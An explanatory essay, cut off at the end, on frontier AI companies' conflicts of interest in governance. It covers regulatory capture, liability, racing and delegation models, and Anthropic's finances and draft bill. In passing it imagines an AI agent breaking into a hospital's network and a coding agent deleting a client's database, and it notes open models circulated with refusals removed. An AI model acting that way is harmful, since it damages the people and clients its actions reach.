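# AI companies in AI governance: profit motives, the public good and who should have the final say

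## Conflicts of interest and the parts AI companies play in governance

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company policies that determine how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. A few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and take part in nearly all of AI governance. To some extent they have to, because they know the most about what their models can do, and without their help regulators would mostly be guessing. But they also have a conflict of interest, because they make their money from what the rules allow. Medicine and law faced the same problem long before AI did, and most of the terms used to describe it come from those fields.

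### What a conflict of interest is

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the usual definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article for the New England Journal of Medicine. A professional's judgment is supposed to serve a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the soundness of research, but the professional also has secondary interests, such as money or promotion. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest is liable to sway that judgment more than it should. Secondary interests are not wrong in themselves. Doctors ought to earn a living, and a problem arises only when they put the fee before the patient.

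On this definition, saying that someone has a conflict of interest doesn't accuse them of anything. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter on medicine that builds on Thompson, stresses that a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives in to it, and that finding one is a judgment about the situation, not the person. The chapter also explains that conflict rules don't rely on examining people's motives because outsiders can rarely read them, institutions' motives are even harder to discern, and money can influence people without their knowing it. Judging professionals by their decisions is also difficult, because most of the people a decision affects can't assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This delay is a serious problem in AI safety, where the whole purpose of a decision may be to prevent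 something that hasn't happened yet.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for new rules and a slower pace of AI development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought that Amodei was surely sincere and also that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term." Both can be true, and outsiders looking at a conflict of interest normally see this mix of apparent sincerity and commercial benefit.

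Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), argues that Thompson's definition is looser than the law's. In law, a person has a conflict of interest only if he has an obligation to serve someone or perform a role, and an incentive or rival loyalty encourages him to breach it. Someone without such an obligation merely has interests, as everyone does.

This objection matters for AI because a company that sells software has no general obligation to put the public first. By Rodwin's test, Google has no conflict of interest when it sets the price of a subscription, but it acquires one when it takes on a job meant to serve somebody else, such as judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Lobbying is a grey area. A company owes a legislator honesty but probably not loyalty, and the danger is that she treats it as a neutral expert anyway. Some frontier companies have made the matter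 simpler by claiming the public interest as their own purpose. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Anthropic's papers, which state that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Outsiders may fairly hold a company to a primary interest it has named itself.

### How large the secondary interest is

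Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because, according to the National Academies, it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and had to disclose its finances to do so. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company was worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including employees' options and restricted shares.

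Anthropic's spending commitments probably matter more for conflicts of interest than better-known figures do. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four quarters of sales at the latest rate would bring in roughly $68 billion. The company isn't about to run out of money, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, but it has bet on growth and will need it. At the third quarter's rate, a week of sales is worth about $1.3 billion. Holding back a new model for a week would cost less than that, because the older models go on selling, but the figure gives some idea of the scale. The National Academies' chapter notes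 that in medicine even gifts of small value may influence a doctor's decisions.

### Whom a company answers to

Shareholders each own part of a company and gain when its value rises. They usually elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board is responsible for pursuing a mission. It can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to owners. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital.

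Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those they serve and not for themselves. As Rodwin explains, a fiduciary holds power over another party's property or affairs. The law requires fiduciaries to be loyal and diligent and to account for what they do. It often forbids them to enter a conflict of interest at all, but where a ban would destroy something valuable, it may allow the conflict if they disclose it fully and the other party consents. For instance, a company may do business with one of its own directors if an independent board or a majority of shareholders knows of the conflict, approves the deal and finds it fair.

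These are strong protections, but they are for shareholders. In an ordinary company, directors owe their duty to the company and its owners, so the strictest conflict rules in business law guard investors against self-dealing managers and do very little for a stranger harmed by the product. (A public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses, widens the duty somewhat.) Economists call the stranger's loss an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients are harmed, and the developer may never pay for it unless a court or a statute intervenes. Externalities can also be good, as when a drug discovered with a model's help saves people who never paid the developer.

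Shareholders don't control the frontier AI companies in the usual way. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal points out that public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. Big investors still have some influence. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, and an investor can complain to management, sell its shares, or sue.

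### Two kinds of governance and six parts to play

"AI governance" can mean the state's rules for companies (statutes, regulations and court orders) or a company's decisions about its own models, such as which to train, when to release them and to whom. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) lists nine kinds of actor, inside and outside a company, who can influence its decisions. They range from workers and investors to the media and governments, though the paper describes management as often the most influential. Its best example is Project Maven, a US military programme for classifying drone video. Google's managers pulled out of it after workers leaked information to the press and then signed an open letter.

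It helps to distinguish a company's decisions about its own products from its decisions about a competitor's, because an arrangement that is tolerable in one case can be alarming in the other. Every company makes the first kind of decision, but very few get to make the second.

Across both kinds, a company can play six parts, which run here from the least power to the most:

- Supplying data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), describes.
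- Advising. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch on AI in June 2026, in a scene that illustrates the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).
- Drafting rules. Anthropic has pitched its own draft of a federal AI safety law to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).
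- Testing its own products. On the day of the listing Amodei said that the talent behind Anthropic's systems must turn even more to "double- and triple-checking" that they are safe, Hindustan Times reports.
- Deciding. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short on safety, as Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, notes.
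- Enforcing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body on the model of the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), though so far it is only a proposal.

The list is ordered by formal power, but a company near the top may have more influence than its position suggests, since whoever supplies the facts can often steer the decision. One company can also play several parts at once. If it chooses the tests, runs them and then makes the decision based on the results, nobody else's judgment is involved.

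Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a conflict of interest. According to CNA, citing Politico, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the law would override some state laws. Four months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

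Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that business interests won out in the draft, and that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than the other frontier labs had done, although he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the text. Such a bill might come from a company guarding its revenue or from someone who honestly believes that an administration should have to go through a judge to order a shutdown. A legislator can't tell which, and doesn't need to. It is more useful for her to compare the bill with a second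 draft from people who don't sell models, and the FRONTIER Act gave her at least a rival text.

### Regulatory capture

When conflicted advice succeeds on a large scale, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it covers instead of the public. In the classic statement of this idea, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler held that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

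Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private party has. An industry with enough political influence can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hobble substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler thought that influential industries usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then want a share of it. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also looked at limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railway station. They allowed only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains, a difference that concern about road wear can't explain.

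David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, makes the same charge against the frontier companies. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could lock in their lead, which would be control over entry in Stigler's sense. The worry is fair, but it also suits executives who fear the frontier companies as competitors, so the people who raise it may have secondary interests too.

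Stigler's thesis is weaker than its fame suggests. He conceded that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurts the industry concerned, but he treated these cases as exceptions. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives its most famous line as the example. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Capture is also a claim about results, so anyone who alleges it has to show whom the rules benefit. An industry can have a glaring conflict of interest and still end up with rules that serve the public.

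### The claim and the case against it

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board after it briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an essay published in The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from the experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, because a nonprofit controlled it and the board had a mandate to uphold its mission. They called on governments to start building regulatory frameworks.

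This testimony comes from two insiders, concerns one company, and gives the losing side's view of a bitter dispute. The word "reliably" is important because they claim that nobody should depend on companies to put anything ahead of profit, not that companies always choose profit. One natural conclusion is that companies should supply technical input while somebody else has the final say.

The argument for leaving decisions to the companies is that the people who built a model understand it better than any official and can switch it off within hours, while Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. Taking a decision away from a company also means giving it to a government, which has its own interests. CNA describes the Trump administration as relying on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain an AI boom. In February 2026, the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon.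 In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

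These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. A company's superior knowledge is a reason to listen to it, but a reason to let it decide only if the knowledge can't be passed on. Speed is a better argument for letting companies decide, at least when the decision is to stop. The point about governments is the most serious, because Thompson's definition fits an official who wants a booming stock market as well as it fits a chief executive. Ramzanali and Lenhart respond by asking Congress for an expert agency with rules to enforce, which would replace the improvised pressure without handing the decision back to the companies.

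Toner and McCauley's argument also assumes that profit can conflict with public safety. A conflict of interest does little harm when both interests favour the same decision, and a company that loses customers whenever its models misbehave has a commercial reason to prevent it. How much the conflict of interest matters therefore depends on how often, and over which decisions, profit and public safety favour different choices.

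## Where profit and the public good diverge

Most of what an AI company does is good for its customers and harms nobody. Four questions help to find the decisions where its conflict of interest matters:

1. Who gains from the decision, and how much?
2. Who bears the harm if it goes wrong, and how much of that harm would the company have to pay for?
3. Which results does the company measure and reward, and which does it merely hope for?
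4. What will its rivals do, and how does that affect its best choice?

Rough answers will do, because even invented numbers can show where the trouble lies.

### An early launch

Suppose a company worth $100 billion can launch a new model now or spend three more months testing it. Launching now would earn an extra $2 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The accident would bankrupt the company, and its owners would lose their $100 billion. They couldn't lose more, because under limited liability shareholders risk only what they have invested.

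The added risk costs the owners 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Launching early gains them $2 billion, so on average they end up $1 billion ahead. The same risk costs society as a whole 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which leaves an expected loss of $3 billion after subtracting the $2 billion gain.

The result depends on how much risk the early launch adds. Both society and the owners do better with an early launch if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points, and both do better waiting if it adds more than 2. Profit and the public good conflict only in between, where the owners gain and society loses. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to users. If having the model three months sooner were worth more than $3 billion to them, the launch would be good for society and a regulator would be wrong to block it.

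### What liability and insurance would change

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In the paper's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected damage. But a risk-neutral company whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care. It may also enter a business it should stay out of.

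The early launch looks very different under different rules:

| Arrangement | Company's expected result from launching early |
|---|---|
| No liability, and the company survives the accident | gains $2bn |
| Full liability, but only $100bn to lose | gains $1bn |
| The same, plus $20bn of insurance at a fair price | gains $0.8bn |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can't tell that the launch is early | gains $2bn |
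| Full insurance, and the insurer charges for the added risk | loses $3bn |

Only the last arrangement stops the launch. Full insurance works if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and raise the premium by $5 billion when it cuts its testing short. If the insurer can't, insurance makes things worse, because the company no longer risks even its own $100 billion. Shavell draws the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general.

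Full insurance against a $500 billion accident probably isn't available. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that much larger catastrophes are almost impossible to insure.

The legal standard also affects whether a company launches early. Under strict liability it pays for any accident it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the model carries a 2% chance of the accident even after full testing, and 3% without it. Under strict liability, launching early raises the owners' risk of losing $100 billion by one percentage point, an expected cost of $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion they would earn, so they launch. Under a negligence rule, a company that waits owes nothing, while one that launches early faces the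 full 3% risk. Its expected cost is $3 billion, which is more than the $2 billion it would earn, so it waits. Shavell finds the same advantage for negligence rules, but they require a court to know how much testing is enough, and that is still in dispute for frontier models.

Some real companies have far more to lose than the invented one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion. Anthropic could now surely pay that much, given the cash it held even before its listing. A company that rich would pay for most of the damage from all but the largest accidents, if a court made it. Limited liability therefore distorts the choices of smaller developers most, and those of the largest companies only when the damage could exceed what they would still be worth after the accident. Their market value rests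 largely on future sales, which a disaster might wipe out.

### A race between two companies

The early launch involved one company deciding alone. In a second invented example, companies A and B each choose whether to test a model fully or skip the tests and release it sooner. The payoffs stand for everything a company's managers care about, including their own wish to avoid doing harm. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

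| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A skips** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and so does B, so they both skip and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions.

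Good intentions don't solve the problem. If company B is going to release an untested model anyway, company A's restraint prevents only the accidents A's own model would have caused, and gives B the customers and revenue. A's managers may well conclude that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, and B's managers may think the same about their own company.

This is also why a company that skips tests may sincerely ask for a law that requires them, although such requests are sometimes hypocritical. Testing alone would lower the company's payoff from 3 to 2, while a rule that binds both companies would raise it to 5. Any fine above 2 for skipping would be enough to make both companies test.

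Much depends on the lone skipper getting 7. Suppose customers deserted any company caught skipping tests, so that a lone skipper got only 4. Each company would then prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to do so, and an inspector who could assure each that the other was testing might be enough. So when a company claims that competition leaves it no choice, whether that is true depends partly on what it would gain by skipping alone.

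*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and their appetite for risk alone didn't explain their decisions. The experiment is limited evidence about AI companies, because the players had no boards, lawyers or customers to restrain them.

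### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what makes the temptation to skip safety precautions larger or smaller. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

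Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also accepts slightly more risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity is halved, the chance falls to zero.

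The payoff table treats testing as all or nothing, but this model shows conditions that a policy might change. Risk falls when the teams are less hostile, when skill counts for more than corner-cutting (a higher μ) and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams.

If the two teams in the example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This seems to count against making companies disclose what their models can do, though the teams in this model choose only once and can't respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Disclosure might therefore help companies keep an agreement, even if it would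 make a race without one more dangerous.

Faster safety research may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game between two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms can cooperate by pausing when they are level and not too far ahead of what is safe. But racing remains an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their models.

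### What gets measured

A company can also neglect safety without any pressure from rivals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure one task but not another. In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and a stronger reward for one draws attention away from the rest. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

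Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it however the employer asks. A bonus for one task shifts their effort toward that task. Their first proposition concerns a home-improvement contractor whose customer can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the customer should pay a flat fee, even though a bonus for finishing on time would be easy to write into the contract.

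An AI company can count its revenue and users every day but not the disasters that its testing prevented. If managers' bonuses and shares depend on growth, the theory predicts that they will put sales ahead of safety, even if everyone at the company cares about safety.

Measuring safety better would help somewhat, but a target based on a fixed set of safety tests would draw effort away from dangers the tests miss, and it might also encourage cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who improved her rating by giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test. They find that it's better to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, and to offer strong rewards only to the first. At an AI company, this suggests that the person who judges whether a model is safe to release should have no sales target or launch bonus.

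This applies only when the tasks compete for attention. If work on one makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task can improve both. Getting a model to follow instructions reliably is probably an example, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon probably doesn't have that double benefit.

### Sincere but biased judgment

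Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with because people don't always know when their interests are affecting their judgment. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave professional auditors at a large accounting firm five accounting problems that had no clear answer. They asked half of the auditors to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, but it appeared even though the auditors were only imagining who employed them.

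In a second experiment, 56 people advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards, each adviser estimated the company's value. Only the experimenter would see the estimate, and advisers could earn money by coming close to the $14 million figure set by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

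How the researchers paid the advisers made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their own side. This suggests that taking away an employee's shares won't make her impartial while she still works for the company. But the sums were small and there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so the result doesn't show that money is harmless.

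Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute a similar bias in judgments of fairness to people evaluating information selectively. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not realize how far it has gone.

This can easily happen in AI safety, because the evidence is ambiguous and the people who interpret it work for the company. In the early-launch example, an executive who honestly estimates the added risk at 0.3 percentage points when it is really 1 will launch believing that society gains, so her sincerity gives a regulator very little evidence that she is right.

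### When companies overstate the risk

A company can also profit by exaggerating danger or by asking for rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. The clearest current case is the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They are generally cheaper than the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and according to Olson, Chinese startups made most of the best ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stand to benefit if open-weight models face more scrutiny.

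Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that AI companies have a reason to want rules that keep competitors out. They spend enormous sums on models but "don't have huge moats," and cheaper alternatives are catching up. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the leading closed American models are just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors. Von Thun believes that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held," but he concludes that governments shouldn't let them form "a safety cartel."

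Rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. A rule that cost every developer $200 million a year would take about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at their latest rate, but it would ruin a startup that earns $100 million. The remedies for judgment-proof companies have the same drawback. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset and insurance requirements may shut out parties with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part.

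The race models make it harder to tell a safety measure from a cartel. Armstrong and colleagues usually find less danger with fewer teams, a result that favors any company that expects to be one of them. The payoff table is also ambiguous because it leaves out customers. If two companies agree to slow down, their payoffs might rise from 3 to 5 because they cause fewer accidents or because they can charge higher prices.

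Von Thun's argument is a reason to check the companies' warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false. Dario Amodei says that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. His commercial interest doesn't make that any less true. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute versions of open models with the refusals removed, and she thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit to security research.

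Some arguments against open models have little to do with safety. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes a claim by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models. Even if Ball is right, that should mainly worry investors in frontier models.

The defenders of open models also have money at stake. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter supporting open models that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later, so the companies don't divide neatly into two camps. Because there are financial interests on both sides, a legislator can't settle the question by discounting whoever stands to profit. It makes more sense to ask whether the danger is real and whether a rule that is easier on small competitors would reduce it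 just as well.

### Where profit and safety agree

Profit often favours safety, especially when the customer is another business. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer invests in safety so it can charge more. Competition among these businesses generally increases this investment. Audits and fines increase it further but cut profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies avoid both drawbacks, but taxpayers pay for them.

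Reputation and liability help in a similar way. If a coding agent deletes a client's database, the client knows immediately whom to blame and can sue or switch to a competitor.

Customers pay mainly for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that won't leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help someone attack another bank. A customer who wants help committing fraud would prefer a model with weaker safeguards.

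The market is also poor at penalizing companies for risks that haven't yet led to harm. A company that takes a 1% chance of a catastrophe will avoid one 99 times out of 100. Its customers will then see a clean record and an earlier release, and a more careful competitor will have lost sales without any visible benefit from its caution.

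## What companies should decide and what they should only advise on

If profit and public safety favor the same choice in some decisions and conflict in others, no single rule is likely to be best for all of them. The simplest rule is that companies advise and never decide. Economists have studied biased experts since the late 1970s, usually with managers or financial advisers in mind, and their results support this rule less than one might expect.

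### A model of a biased expert

Suppose a government has to choose how permissive a rule for AI models should be. The rule is a number, with higher numbers more permissive. The best rule for the public, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows x. The company would prefer x + b, where b is its bias. If the rule turns out to be a, the public loses (a − x)², so an error twice as large does four times the harm.

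Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through this model for people who buy financial advice. The table applies his results to a company with a small bias and one with a large bias, and gives the public's average loss:

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Company advises, government decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Company decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
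| Company decides up to a cap | 0.0087 (cap at 0.9) | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |

Without advice, the government's best guess is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

Advice improves on this only if the government can believe some of it. If the government took the company's word for x, the company would report x + b. If the government then subtracted b, the company would add more, so precise claims can't be credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the expert reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. With b = 0.1 there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The government chooses the middle of whichever one the company names, either 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the company wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it has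 no reason to lie about which interval x is in. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. Once b reaches 0.25, no such division is stable and the advice conveys no information.

If the company decides freely, it always chooses x + b. The error is always b, so the loss is b².

The third possibility is to let the company choose any number up to a cap, c. When x is below c − b, the company chooses x + b and the public loses b². When x is higher, the company chooses c and the public loses (c − x)². Averaging over all values of x gives

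L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. Putting that value back into the formula gives

L = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

This cap is the best because it is the government's best single guess for the cases in which it binds. It binds when x is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the cap, 1 − b, is the midpoint of that range.

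Ottaviani credits this result to Bengt Holmström. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no other binding arrangement does better in this model, even one that picks rules partly at random, as long as nobody can pay the company for its answer. If b is above 0.5, the best cap gives the company no useful discretion, and the government can simply fix the rule at 0.5. The exact numbers depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, but *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that free choice within a range is also the best arrangement under more general conditions if the expert's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating.

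### When a biased company should decide

A company with a small bias does less harm by deciding than by advising. When the bias b is 0.1, the public loses three times as much by taking the company's advice as by letting it decide. Delegation uses everything the company knows and adds a small constant error, while advice loses most of the information. Ottaviani shows that in this model free delegation beats advice whenever the advice conveys any information. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) extends the result to a wider class of preferences, provided the bias is small enough. This counts against the simple claim that companies should have input but never the final say. A government that insisted on settling every technical detail would often make worse decisions than the company would.

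A strongly biased company shouldn't be left to decide freely. If its bias is above about 0.29, the public would do better if the government ignored the company and guessed. But a cap beats both free delegation and advice for any bias up to 0.5. To enforce it, the government only needs to see what the company has chosen, and doesn't need to know x. Because the company's bias is towards permissiveness, the cap can leave it free to be as strict as it likes. A company that finds a fault in its model could still switch the model off within hours without asking anybody.

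Taking a company's advice literally is worse than any of this. Ottaviani considers an adviser who knows that some listeners will take him literally but can't tell which ones. He exaggerates by b/(1 − p), where b is his bias and p is the share of listeners who correct for it. With b = 0.1 and half of the listeners credulous, he recommends a rule 0.2 too permissive. Listeners who correct for his bias subtract 0.2 and learn the truth, but the credulous ones lose 0.04, four times what they would lose by openly handing him the decision.

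Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person delegating worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One plausible reason is that an expert who fears a veto shapes his proposals to survive it and so reveals less. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) disputes the general claim with a model in which it fails. Dessein and Marino may not disagree much about the worst AI accidents, because the conflict there can be extreme, as in the early-launch example.

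All of this assumes that the company already knows the answer, but somebody has to pay for the research. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study an expert who must make an effort to learn the truth. He has little reason to do so if he can't act on what he finds, which is another argument for giving him discretion. They also find that the best set of permitted choices may exclude the one he would make without investigating, so that he is worse off if he stays ignorant. A loose equivalent for AI would be to forbid a company to release an untested model on its usual terms.

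By contrast, Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to learn about. If he will make the decision, he finds out only what is best for himself. If he has to persuade someone who discounts self-serving research, he may choose to learn things that are equally useful to both of them, and in those cases advice works better than delegation. Similarly, a company that can release models as it pleases has a strong reason to study what its customers want. If it had to convince a regulator first, it would have more reason to study how its models might affect everyone else.

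### Checkable evidence and opposing experts

Advice is worth so little in the first model because nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such advice with verifiable information, which people can withhold but can't falsify.

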